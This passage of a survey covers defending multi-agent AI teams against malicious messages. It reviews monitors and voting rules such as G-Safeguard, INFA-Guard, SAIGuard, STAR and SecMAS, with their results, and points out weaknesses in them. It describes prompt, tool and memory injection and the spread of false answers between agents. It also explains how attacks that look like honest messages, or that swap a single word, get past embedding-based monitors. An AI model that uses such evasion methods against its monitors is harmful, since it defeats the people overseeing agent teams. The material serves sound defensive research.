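IBAL, a framework by Lee and colleagues, takes a similar approach to agents' observations. It repeatedly splits the team into two groups and estimates how much each entry of one group's observations reveals about the other group's actions. It then blanks the most revealing entries and alters actions to disrupt coordination. In a StarCraft example with one unit in the first group and seven in the second, the 35 entries it blanked were the ones that showed the other seven. Teams trained this way did better than teams trained with earlier robust methods under a range of attacks, and substantially better when some agents were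 missing. IBAL doesn't attack messages, but it shows that the approach also works on observations.

A receiver trained with masked channels learns to manage without a message, but this training never requires it to learn to reject a false one. Spreading the receiver's reliance across channels still helps somewhat against false messages. Suppose a receiver averages reports from four drones with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and retraining changes each weight to 0.25. An attacker who adds 8 kilometres to the most heavily weighted report shifts the estimate by 5.6 kilometres before retraining and 2 kilometres afterward. An attacker who captures a random drone and adds the same error shifts the estimate by 2 kilometres on average in both cases, because the weights still add up to 1. Larger errors also still get through, since adding 80 kilometres to one report shifts the evenly weighted estimate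 by 20 kilometres.

Retraining also can't give the other agents information that only one agent has. If a single drone has flown over the ravine, the others can only relay its report, whether it is true or false.

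## Detecting and repairing malicious messages in language-model teams

Retraining is rarely an option when the agents are language models. A designer usually takes trained models, gives each one a written role, and lets them exchange text for a few rounds before the team settles on an answer. The models did not learn to communicate together, so they have no shared protocol to make robust.

Text also lets an attacker send instructions along with false claims. Suppose three language models coordinate the search for the hiker. One reads phone records, one reads weather reports and one directs the drones. The message "The phone last connected near the eastern ravine, so recall the western drones" contains both a claim and an instruction, and the receiver may obey the instruction without checking the claim. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such teams,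 describes attacks in which outside content passes through honest specialists to an agent that controls a privileged tool, so the agent that does the damage may never have had direct contact with the attacker.

False answers also spread by persuasion. Language models revise their answers after reading one another's, and an honest agent that adopts a false answer starts arguing for it. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on common-sense questions with a team running on DeepSeek-V3. The share of the agents' outputs that were wrong or malicious rose from 24% before any discussion to 76% after three rounds.

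### Scoring agents on the interaction graph

G-Safeguard is a central monitor that reads every message, whereas most of the earlier defenses run inside each receiver. After each round:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The monitor builds a graph with a node for each agent. Each link carries a vector for the messages sent along it.
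3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using its neighbors' vectors and their messages, then outputs the probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The monitor cuts the outgoing links of suspects before the next round.

The network learns from labeled conversations in which some agents were attackers.

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. Prompt injection corrupts an agent's instructions, a tool attack hides instructions in an external tool's output, and a memory attack plants false records. The table gives the percentage of wrong or malicious outputs, which they call the attack success rate.

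| Attack, model and layout | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defense | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common-sense questions, DeepSeek-V3, random | 23.8 | 76.3 | 32.2 |
| Injection, general knowledge, DeepSeek-V3, star | 6.7 | 45.8 | 7.3 |
| Injection, school mathematics, GPT-4o, random | 9.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Tool, GPT-4o-mini, star | 2.7 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
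| Tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | 6.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Memory, Llama 3.1 70B, star | 8.5 | 50.6 | 20.2 |

In the best cases, cutting links returns the error rate to about its level before the discussion. Without the defense, densely linked teams running on DeepSeek-V3 or Llama answered fewer than half of the common-sense questions correctly. The school mathematics attack barely worked even without the defense. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tool attack did more harm with G-Safeguard than without it on all four layouts tested.

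A detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked on much larger ones. With 65 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%. But the detector can respond only after harmful messages appear, and by then they have usually misled some agents.

### Separating attackers from the agents they mislead

Cutting off an attacker doesn't correct the agents it has already misled. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call an agent *infected* if the attacker doesn't control it and it started with a right answer but now gives a wrong one. In their experiment, attackers were active for only one round. Attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for the memory attack and 30% higher for the tool attack when the defense dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

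INFA-Guard gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. The inputs include the distance between the vectors for the agent's latest and previous messages, which is large when the agent changes its stance.

It also uses the links between agents to correct inconsistent flags. When it flags an agent as infected but none of that agent's neighbors, it clears the agent if the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the infection score isn't rising. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbor.

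Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that every infected agent has an attacker or another infected agent next to it. The proof overlooks honest mistakes. An agent that was wrong from the start is neither an attacker nor infected under their definition, but it can persuade a neighbor to abandon a correct answer. The rule is a sensible guide to where to look, but it could lead the monitor to accuse an honest agent.

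INFA-Guard repairs the team by replacing each attacker with a copy of the least suspicious agent and having GPT-4o rewrite the infected agents' replies. The next table gives results after three rounds for randomly linked teams running on GPT-4o-mini. For tool attacks, "accuracy" is the share of cases in which most agents resisted.

| Task | Attack success: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-Guard | Team accuracy: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-Guard |
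|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 59.3 / 31.7 / 23.3 | 41.7 / 68.3 / 76.7 |
| General knowledge | 41.0 / 17.5 / 15.0 | 60.0 / 81.7 / 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 18.0 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 81.7 / 93.3 / 93.3 |
| Tool attack | 67.5 / 13.1 / 2.1 | 33.3 / 88.7 / 98.3 |
| Memory attack | 38.3 / 18.0 / 6.1 | 63.3 / 83.3 / 96.7 |

With the larger model Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard also beat G-Safeguard in most tests, although a rival called AgentSafe did better against the tool attack. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Nearly all the accuracy figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 test cases per task, so the gap on general knowledge would be two questions.

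The rewriting step further complicates the comparison with G-Safeguard, because GPT-4o is prompted to give the correct answer as well as remove malicious content. GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so part of the gain may come from a better model answering the question. A drawback of replacing attackers with copies is that one agent's opinion appears several times in the discussion and counts more than once in any vote.

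### Judging a message before delivery

Detecting a malicious message at the end of a round is too late if the message has already persuaded an agent to email a password to a stranger. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each message before it reaches its recipient.

SAIGuard represents each agent as a vector that encodes its role, memory, tools and history. It adds the incoming message's vector to the recipient's vector, and a two-layer graph network spreads the effect to agents up to two links away. A decoder then reconstructs the resulting vectors for each agent and for the team as a whole. Like the first stage of *FAST-IDS*, SAIGuard trains only on clean data and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack.

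It sets the alarm threshold from the errors on clean conversations:

$$\tau = \mathrm{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If the clean errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10, the threshold is about 6.4. The usual rule of the mean plus three standard deviations would put it at 13.4, because a single odd conversation inflates both figures.

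When SAIGuard flags a message from outside the team, it blocks the message or substitutes a harmless one. When an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and has the sender write it again. Isolating the sender would deprive the team of that agent's help. Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents, with three attacks on each team. The table shows averages over four layouts.

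| Attack | Accuracy: none / G-Safeguard / SAIGuard | Attack success: none / G-Safeguard / SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.6 / 87.3 / 88.0 | 19.3 / 9.4 / 8.5 |
| Tool attack | 40.2 / 66.9 / 88.2 | 54.1 / 18.1 / 9.6 |
| Memory attack | 52.7 / 77.8 / 94.3 | 51.2 / 39.7 / 3.4 |
| Altered messages | 77.7 / 86.1 / 89.0 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 0.0 |

SAIGuard's gains against tool and memory attacks are large, but "simulation" overstates what the method does. SAIGuard never runs the language models on the message, and its training never compares the predicted state with what the agents write next. Herald's predictor, by contrast, was trained to match the messages that agents would have received. Removing the simulation lowered the detector's F1 score on the memory task only from 98.7% to 96.0%, so most of the detection works without it.

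SAIGuard also intervenes earlier than competing defenses. It can remove a harmful input before an agent turns malicious, while G-Safeguard checks only what the agent says afterward. This advantage disappears if the attacker runs one of the agents directly, because the corrupted instructions never pass through the guard, and asking that agent to rewrite its message produces another false one.

### Correcting a message sentence by sentence

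A malicious reply often contains true statements as well. STAR, introduced by Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tries to keep those. A language model reads each reply, marks every sentence as true or false with a confidence between 0 and 1, and writes a correction for each false one. The reply's suspicion score adds up the confidences of its false sentences:

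$$\Omega_i = \sum_{m\,:\,\text{judged false}} \rho_{i,m}.$$

If $\Omega_i$ exceeds 0.3, STAR inserts the corrections into the reply and leaves the agent out of the final vote.

One test question asks why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, and the right answer is "concert". A malicious agent argues for "building" in three sentences. STAR accepts the first two, which describe what a concert's equipment needs, and marks the conclusion false with a confidence of 0.4, which is enough to trigger a correction.

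Because the score is a sum, a long honest reply is more likely to cross the limit than a short one. If each honest sentence has a 5% chance of a false mark with a confidence above 0.3, a ten-sentence reply has a 40% chance of crossing the limit. Luo and colleagues report that STAR found over 70% of malicious agents in every setting, but they don't report how often it flagged honest ones.

The experiments used teams of five agents, two of them malicious, with 400 questions per task. Without a defense, average accuracy was 30.3% when the two attackers coordinated their arguments and 35.7% when they worked separately. The table shows results for the coordinated attack, averaged over Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo. "Attack success" means the team chose the attackers' answer.

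| Task | Accuracy: none / G-Safeguard / STAR | Attack success: none / G-Safeguard / STAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 46.9 / 71.3 / 80.9 | 50.8 / 24.1 / 10.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 25.9 / 49.2 / 72.1 | 71.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 18.2 / 57.3 / 55.7 | 79.8 / 34.2 / 31.8 |

STAR has no clear lead on logic puzzles, perhaps because a bad argument can consist entirely of true sentences. Overall, correction accounted for most of STAR's benefit. On common-sense questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, STAR reached 74.3%, compared with 30.8% without the corrections and 63.5% without the exclusion from voting. A team using STAR needs about twice as many tokens as an undefended team.

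The earlier objection to reconstruction applies here. A model that can correct a false statement about general knowledge could probably have answered the question itself, and a checker that hasn't seen the hiker's phone records can't correct a false report about them. Luo and colleagues also don't report accuracy without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of STAR's gain comes from recovery and how much from the checker's own knowledge.

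### Trust scores from a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) tries to detect bad messages from a model's attention patterns as it processes them. The method, A-Trust, gives the message and its context to Llama 3.1 8B and records how strongly each of the model's 32 attention heads attends to the message, averaged over layers. Six small classifiers use these 32 numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate is over its limit, the system drops the message. If factual accuracy is borderline, the system first consults a second model with web search.

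The classifiers were trained on over 20,000 messages, and each bad message fails exactly one of the six criteria. In tests on physics questions, programming, multi-step questions and mathematics, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. GPT-4o caught only 50% to 68% of malicious messages when asked to rate them. The attention patterns therefore contained evidence that a model's ratings did not reflect.

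A-Trust's effect depended on the attack. In fully linked teams answering physics questions, an attack that rewrites messages in transit succeeded 94.6% of the time without A-Trust and 23.5% with it. Another attack, which corrupts an agent's profile, raised the error rate from 39.6% to 68.3%, and A-Trust lowered it to 47.9%. With no attack, A-Trust raised the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the loss as below 2%.

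The system can also expel any agent whose messages it flagged in more than 80% of the last 20 queries. This removed every attacker and no honest agent. However, an attacker that lied in only half its messages would be flagged a little under half the time and could stay indefinitely.

### When malicious messages resemble honest ones

G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard and SAIGuard all start from text embeddings, so they depend on malicious messages looking different from honest ones. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that earlier tests made detection too easy because the attackers wrote in an obviously different style.

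Their argument is partly mathematical. Suppose a detector gives each embedding $h$ a score $s(h)$ and accepts scores of at least 0. Suppose also that every honest message scores at least $\gamma$ and that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The detector must then accept every message within a distance of $\gamma/L$ of an honest one. If $\gamma = 4$ and $L = 2$, it accepts anything within 2 units. Training on conspicuous attacks encourages a large $\gamma$, which widens the region around honest messages where an attacker can go undetected.

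Zhang and colleagues ran three attacks to test whether a message inside this gap can still mislead agents, which the theorem doesn't show. The attack messages stayed close to honest ones or were otherwise hard to separate from them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the results under attack averaged over all three attacks.

| Model and task | No attack or defense | Attack, no defense | Attack, G-Safeguard | Attack, confidence-based defense |
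|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed reasoning | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mixed reasoning | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

G-Safeguard gave almost no protection in three of these five cases and made things much worse in one, probably by silencing honest agents. It still worked well on mathematics with Qwen3, so embeddings don't always fail. INFA-Guard and SAIGuard have not been tested against these attacks.

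The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' own defense, which uses the sender's uncertainty while writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The defense measures uncertainty at each position by the entropy of these probabilities, the quantity $H$ in Herald's verifier, which is high when many tokens seem plausible. It averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the average into a confidence score, with higher entropy giving lower confidence. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or shows receivers the scores and tells them to discount messages with low ones.

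This defense makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that someone trustworthy can read the token probabilities from the sender's model, which is possible if one operator runs the whole team. An outside agent could supply invented probabilities, much as a compromised sender in T2MAC could claim more evidence than it had. The second is that a model is less confident when it argues for a falsehood, but an honest agent facing a hard question is also less confident. The attacks were designed to evade detection based on embeddings, so an attacker that aims for confident wording might do better.

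Both kinds of signal work best early, because honest agents start to repeat what the attacker told them. Without pruning, the confidence score's ability to pick out attackers fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, on a scale where 0.5 appears to mean guessing. With pruning from the start, it was still 0.75 in the third round. The signals also faded faster in densely linked teams. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when every agent was linked to every other, and 16% when only about a tenth of the possible links existed.

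### How far the results can be compared

Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works on evaluation and concluded that closely related studies use different threat models, units of analysis, metrics and standards of evidence. Among the studies above, for example, G-Safeguard's tests measure "attack success" as the share of bad outputs, while STAR's measure it as the share of team decisions that matched what the attackers wanted.

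Even the same defense on the same task gets very different scores. Three of the papers tested G-Safeguard against memory attacks built from the same source, with GPT-4o-mini and three rounds of discussion:

| Tested by | Layouts | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, G-Safeguard | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average of four | 16.3% | 10.5% | 36% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random | 38.3% | 18.0% | 53% |
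| Shi and colleagues | Average of four | 51.2% | 39.7% | 22% |

The undefended rates differ by a factor of three, so a defense's score in one paper is a poor guide to how it would rank in another. Comparisons within a single paper are safer, though each of these papers ranks its own method first.

Yang and colleagues also ask whether a failure depends on the agents interacting. A model that falls for a planted instruction when working alone will do so in a team too, so fixing this failure isn't evidence that a defense stops attacks from spreading between agents. They recommend rerunning the attack with the relevant link between agents removed. G-Safeguard's error rates before discussion serve roughly this purpose, and they show that most of the harm in its common-sense test with DeepSeek-V3 came from the discussion. STAR's main results cover only the team's final answers, so they can't separate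 harm caused by interaction from errors the agents would have made alone.

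## Voting and consensus rules for language-model teams

A team can limit a malicious agent's influence by voting, without identifying the agent. Voting is simple when the agents choose from a list. Suppose ten language models choose between an eastern and a western ravine, and at most $C = 2$ of them are malicious. If east wins by more than two votes, it also leads among the honest agents, because removing the malicious votes reduces its lead by at most two. A 7–3 result therefore shows that most honest agents chose east, but a 6–4 result doesn't, since the honest agents may have split 4–4.

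Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in how their own protocol handled ties. In the protocol, ten agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The eight honest agents split 5–3 between "insufficient" and "support", and two malicious agents voted "support", making it 5–5. The published tie-break rule favored "support", so the protocol certified a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Requiring a lead of at least one vote stopped this in their tests but doesn't always prevent it. If the honest agents split 4–3–1 between "insufficient", "support" and "refute", two malicious votes give "support" a 5–4 lead.

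Votes are harder to count when agents answer in free text. A person would treat "The hiker is probably in the eastern ravine" and "Search east first" as the same answer, but a program that compares strings would not. The team therefore needs some way to judge whether two answers agree, and an attacker may be able to exploit it.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

One option is for each receiver to judge the answers itself. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do this in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which needs no central monitor. Each agent answers the question, then asks its own model to score that answer from 0 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right). In every round after that, it does the following:

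1. It sends its current answer to its neighbors.
2. It scores each neighbor's answer, using a prompt that tells the model to solve the problem independently first.
3. It looks at the neighbors that scored below its own answer and drops up to $F$ of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for a revised answer. The model may keep its old one.

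In SAC, $F$ is an upper limit on the number of unreliable neighbors a reliable agent has. Unreliable agents include honest ones whose models are too weak to answer well. If an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, then with $F = 2$ it drops the answers scored 0.4 and 0.1. Trimming numerical values removes both extremes, but SAC removes only low-scoring answers because a high score is no reason for suspicion.

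The network must be $(F+1)$-robust, which is a weaker condition than the $(2F+1)$-robustness that trimming needs in QD-learning. This is enough because each agent drops at most $F$ neighbors instead of $2F$, so at least one agent's answers can still reach everyone else, directly or through others.

The surviving links may run through an attacker, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable agents stay connected to one another doesn't follow. For example, seven agents that are all linked, with $F = 3$, meet the condition. Suppose six are honest and the seventh is an attacker. The honest agents could form two camps of three that rate each other's answers poorly. Each honest agent then drops the three members of the other camp and keeps its two companions and the attacker. This leaves the attacker as the only link between the camps, and it can send each camp's own answer back to that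 camp.

### What SAC's guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues prove that every answer a receiver keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. This does not guarantee that the kept answers are correct. A receiver that is confidently wrong may score its own answer 0.9 and the correct ones 0.2, and so drop correct answers, a failure that Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

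The proof also doesn't account for receivers with little confidence in their own answers. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, two reliable neighbors' answers 0.8 and 0.9, and an attacker's answer 0.2. No answer scores below 0.1, so the agent keeps them all, including the attacker's. The guarantee fails because the attacker's score is below 0.8, the lowest score for a reliable agent's answer. If the receiver itself counts as reliable, the lowest score becomes 0.1, and the guarantee holds but is very weak. The practical harm may be small, because the model still receives the attacker's low score and is instructed to prefer higher-scoring answers.

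### Results with seven agents

The main tests ran for six rounds with four agents using a strong model, two using a weak one, and one attacker. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence senders report in their own answers, and the attacker always claimed full confidence. The table shows percent accuracy on a fully connected network.

| Task and strong model | Questions | CP-WBFT, before and after | SAC, before and after | Majority of honest agents after: CP-WBFT / SAC |
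|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 30 | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 16.7 / 83.3 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 | 49.0 / 78.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 500 | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 | 47.2 / 74.6 |

The before-and-after figures look low next to the last column, apparently because they average all seven agents, including the attacker. Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, but the gap between the methods is far too large to be noise. The gap mostly shows that a receiver shouldn't trust a sender's own confidence. Relying on that confidence was also a weakness of T2MAC's evidence counts.

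The tests provide less evidence about how well SAC resists a capable attacker. The attacker sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, which is easy to score low, and never tried to write a plausible wrong solution.

The comparison omits a plain vote on the agents' first answers, which would have been the most accurate method in one test. In that test, four agents running GPT-5.6 faced three attackers on competition mathematics. All four answered every question correctly at first, so a majority vote would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 10% with CP-WBFT. Discussion helped more when some agents were weak. In the 500-question test, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

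### Choosing the most typical answer

SecMAS, introduced by Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, involves no discussion. A manager gives the same subtask to a group of $m$ agents, at most $f$ of them malicious, and each answers independently. An embedding model turns each answer $k$ into a vector $e_k$. The score of an answer is its total similarity to the $m-f-2$ other answers most like it:

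$$S_k = \sum_{l \in N_k} \cos(e_k, e_l),$$

where $N_k$ is that set of similar answers. The manager uses the answer with the highest score. This is essentially Krum applied to text.

With ten agents and $f = 2$, each score is the sum of six similarities. Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to the malicious ones, and the two attackers send identical text. An honest answer scores $6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$. A malicious answer scores $1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, because only one other answer is identical to it.

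The honest answers' lead shrinks quickly as the number of attackers grows. With four attackers and $f = 4$, each score is the sum of four similarities, and the honest answers win by only 3.6 to 3.5. If the similarity between honest answers were 0.85, the attackers would win.

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two malicious agents in a group of ten. Their strongest attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers, such as summarizing them or choosing the most confident one. Against SecMAS it succeeded at most 2% of the time, even when the attacker knew the rule and could see the honest answers. This is better evidence than most defenses for language-model teams have, because the attack adapted to the defense.

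Setting $f$ to 1 when there were two attackers made SecMAS vulnerable. This is hard to explain from the formula, because lowering $f$ adds a neighbor to every score, which widens the honest lead from 1.9 to 2.3 in the ten-agent example.

### When one word reverses the answer

SecMAS also has a proved bound. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than $1-\epsilon$ to the true answer, then the chosen answer has a similarity of more than

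$$1 - K^2\epsilon, \qquad K = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

A malicious answer can win only by being close to several honest ones. With ten agents and $f = 2$, $K^2$ is about 10.2, so the bound is 0.49 if honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the truth.

In the tests without an attack, the team's final answers had an average similarity to the truth of only about 0.78. If the individual answers were no closer than that, the bound would be about −1.2, which is meaningless because cosine similarity can't go below −1.

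A second theorem limits how similar the chosen answer can be to the one the attacker wants. Let $c$ be the similarity between the attacker's answer and the true one. The limit is

$$c + 2K\sqrt{\epsilon(1-c)} - K^2\epsilon .$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the formula gives 0.85. It makes sense only while $\epsilon$ is below $(1-c)/K^2$. At $c = 1$, where the two answers coincide, it would give a similarity to the truth below $1-K^2\epsilon$, but the first theorem gives one above.

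This matters because changing one word can reverse an answer. "Recall the western drones" and "Recall the eastern drones" would probably have very similar embeddings. Suppose both attackers copy one honest answer but swap that word, and their text has a similarity of 0.97 to the original and 0.9 to the other four honest answers. Each malicious answer scores $1 + 0.97 + 4 \times 0.9 = 5.57$, and the original scores $2 \times 0.97 + 4 \times 0.9 = 5.54$. The reversed answer wins, and even a guaranteed similarity of 0.95 to the truth wouldn't exclude it. The tests don't cover this case, because the attackers' target answers had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the truth.

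Xu and colleagues studied attackers who left the verdict alone and corrupted only the reasons for it. One honest explanation in ten was more than 0.99 radians (57 degrees) from the center of the honest group, while the median attack was 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A cutoff that accepts nearly all the honest explanations therefore accepts most of the attacks too. At a setting that flagged 5% of honest explanations, a fine-tuned embedding model caught 0% to 8% of the attacks. A simple wording check that needed no training caught 38% to 80%.

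A stricter output format made the honest answers about twenty times less spread out without bringing the attacks any closer to them, so the attacks became the outliers. For a search team, this suggests putting the decision in fixed fields, such as "recall: west", and counting those fields, with free text used only for explanation.

Xu and colleagues prove that when the decision is a label, also checking the agents' reasons doesn't strengthen the guarantee. With ten agents and $C = 2$, a group with matching reasons needs at least seven members to guarantee the honest verdict. But seven votes against three is already a lead of more than two, so counting the labels would have been enough.

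### Voting over subsets of memories

Many agents keep notes from earlier conversations and consult them later. A user can plant a false note, which then works like a corrupted message. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) adapts subset voting to this problem. The system signs every note it writes, which keeps out notes that someone inserts directly into the database. The signature doesn't verify that a note is true, so an ordinary user can still get a false one signed.

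The agent answers each question by a vote. It retrieves the $m$ notes most relevant to the question, draws five of them at random, and answers. It repeats this five times with fresh draws. A judge model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the agent returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of 20 notes is false, each draw includes it with probability $p = 5/20$. The malicious label wins a majority only if at least three of the five draws include the false note, so its chance of winning is at most

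$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} p^i (1-p)^{5-i} = 10.4\% .$$

The measured rates came from 450 trials each, covering 15 questions about company policy.

| Notes retrieved | False notes | Proved limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Without the vote, the attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time. The measured rates are close to the limits, so one false note in a draw was usually enough to mislead the model. Protection therefore depends on having many honest notes for each false one. The vote also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

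The proof wrongly assumes that a malicious label needs more than half the votes to win. With three labels, five answers can split 2–2–1, and the malicious label may win the tie. Allowing for such ties raises the limit from 10.4% to about 37%. Giving an answer only when a label has more than half the votes would make the assumption correct.

Sharma also shows why exact text is a poor basis for a vote. Honest answers vary in wording, especially when the model has to say that it doesn't know, while a planted claim tends to come out the same way each time. Two identical malicious answers can therefore beat three honest ones that all differ. On the same answers to 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote compared text and 13.3% when it compared labels. (The second figure was lucky, since the rate in that setup was 37.8% over the longer test.)

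However, the labels require a judge that can recognize a malicious answer. Such a judge could discard malicious answers without a vote, but the method returns one if "malicious" is the most common label. A more realistic judge would have to group answers by meaning without knowing which group is right.

### Errors that agents share

All these rules rely on honest agents mostly being right, and they improve accuracy most when agents make different mistakes. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time. If half of each agent's errors are shared by all the agents, the vote is right about 89% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 90%.

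Agents that run on the same model are likely to share errors. When they do, their wrong answers agree closely, so a vote accepts them and SecMAS gives them high scores. SAC has the same problem because each agent scores answers with the same model that wrote its own. The assumed limit on the number of corrupted agents may also be too low, because a planted document that fools one copy of the model will probably fool the others that read it.

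SAC's commonsense test is consistent with agents making the same errors. The strong agents were right 83% of the time before the discussion, and the majority of honest agents was right 83% of the time after it. If six agents with that starting accuracy had made independent errors, a simple majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the test had only 30 questions, so the difference is two or three questions, and the discussion may have spread some mistakes.

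Using different models is the obvious remedy for shared honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues varied the number of models in the pool from two to eight and found that attacks succeeded less often with more models. This supports the remedy only indirectly, because they measured attacks rather than shared mistakes. Different models may also express the same answer in less similar ways, and SecMAS depends on honest answers being similar.

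## What the defenses cost in cooperative performance

A defense can lower a team's performance even when nobody is attacking. It may discard a genuine warning, use fewer messages than are available, or delay a decision too long. Papers on defenses mostly report results under attack, so these losses are easy to miss.

Four measurements cover most of the cost:

- The defended team's clean performance, compared with that of the undefended team.
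- The defended team's return, compared with that of a team that never communicates. Sun and colleagues mark this level in their results, while Yu and colleagues leave it out.
- The number of honest messages that the defense alters or drops. This count treats all messages alike, although they matter to very different degrees. If four drones place the hiker at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 kilometres, dropping one report moves the average by about 30 metres at most. Dropping the only report from a ravine may mean nobody looks there.
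- The added computation and delay.

### The share of the benefit that survives

The first two measurements combine into the share of communication's benefit that a defense keeps, the measure already used for Herald and for shared perception:

$$B = \frac{V_{\text{defended}} - V_{\text{alone}}}{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{alone}}}.$$

$V_{\text{alone}}$ is the score without messages, $V_{\text{full}}$ is the undefended score when every message is honest, and $V_{\text{defended}}$ is the score with the defense on. $B$ is 1 if the defense leaves the score at $V_{\text{full}}$, 0 if the defended team scores the same as it would without messages, and negative if it scores lower than that.

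Li and colleagues' tests of ROBOSAC provide all the numbers needed to calculate how much the defense reduces cooperative performance. In ROBOSAC, a car looks for a group of teammates whose data fits its own view. The car had five teammates. In the tests with the defense, one of them was an attacker and the car looked for three honest ones.

| Setting | Average precision | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
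| All five teammates honest, all used | 81.3 | 100% |
| Three honest teammates used | 78.0 | 81% |
| ROBOSAC, up to seven draws | 77.3 | 78% |
| ROBOSAC, up to three draws | 74.8 | 63% |
| ROBOSAC, one draw | 69.8 | 35% |
| Own lidar only | 63.5 | 0% |
| One attacker, no defense | 39.7 | −134% |

With seven draws, the calculation is $(77.3 - 63.5)/(81.3 - 63.5) = 13.8/17.8$, or 78%. Dividing 77.3 by 81.3 would give 95%, but on that scale a car that ignored every message would score 78%.

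With seven draws the car falls 4.0 points short of full collaboration, and 3.3 of those points come from settling for three teammates. It would lose the same 3.3 points with no attacker around. It could avoid this by trying all five teammates first, at the price of one extra pass through the network whenever an attacker is present. (This assumes that the honest result passes the consistency check, which it may not if the teammates see a lot that the car can't.)

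### How many witnesses a vote needs

Subset voting can instead outvote a lone witness, the only agent to have observed something relevant. In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If each pair gets a vote, only 8 pairs include the witness's message, so the witness can lose by 28 votes to 8.

Suppose $w$ of the nine senders have seen the hiker in a ravine. Every subset that includes at least one of them proposes flying there, and all the others propose continuing the search. The ravine wins if

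$$\binom{9}{k} - \binom{9-w}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{9}{k}.$$

The table compares the number of witnesses this takes with the number of false messages that subset voting tolerates under its condition for continuous actions.

| Subset size $k$ | False messages tolerated | Witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

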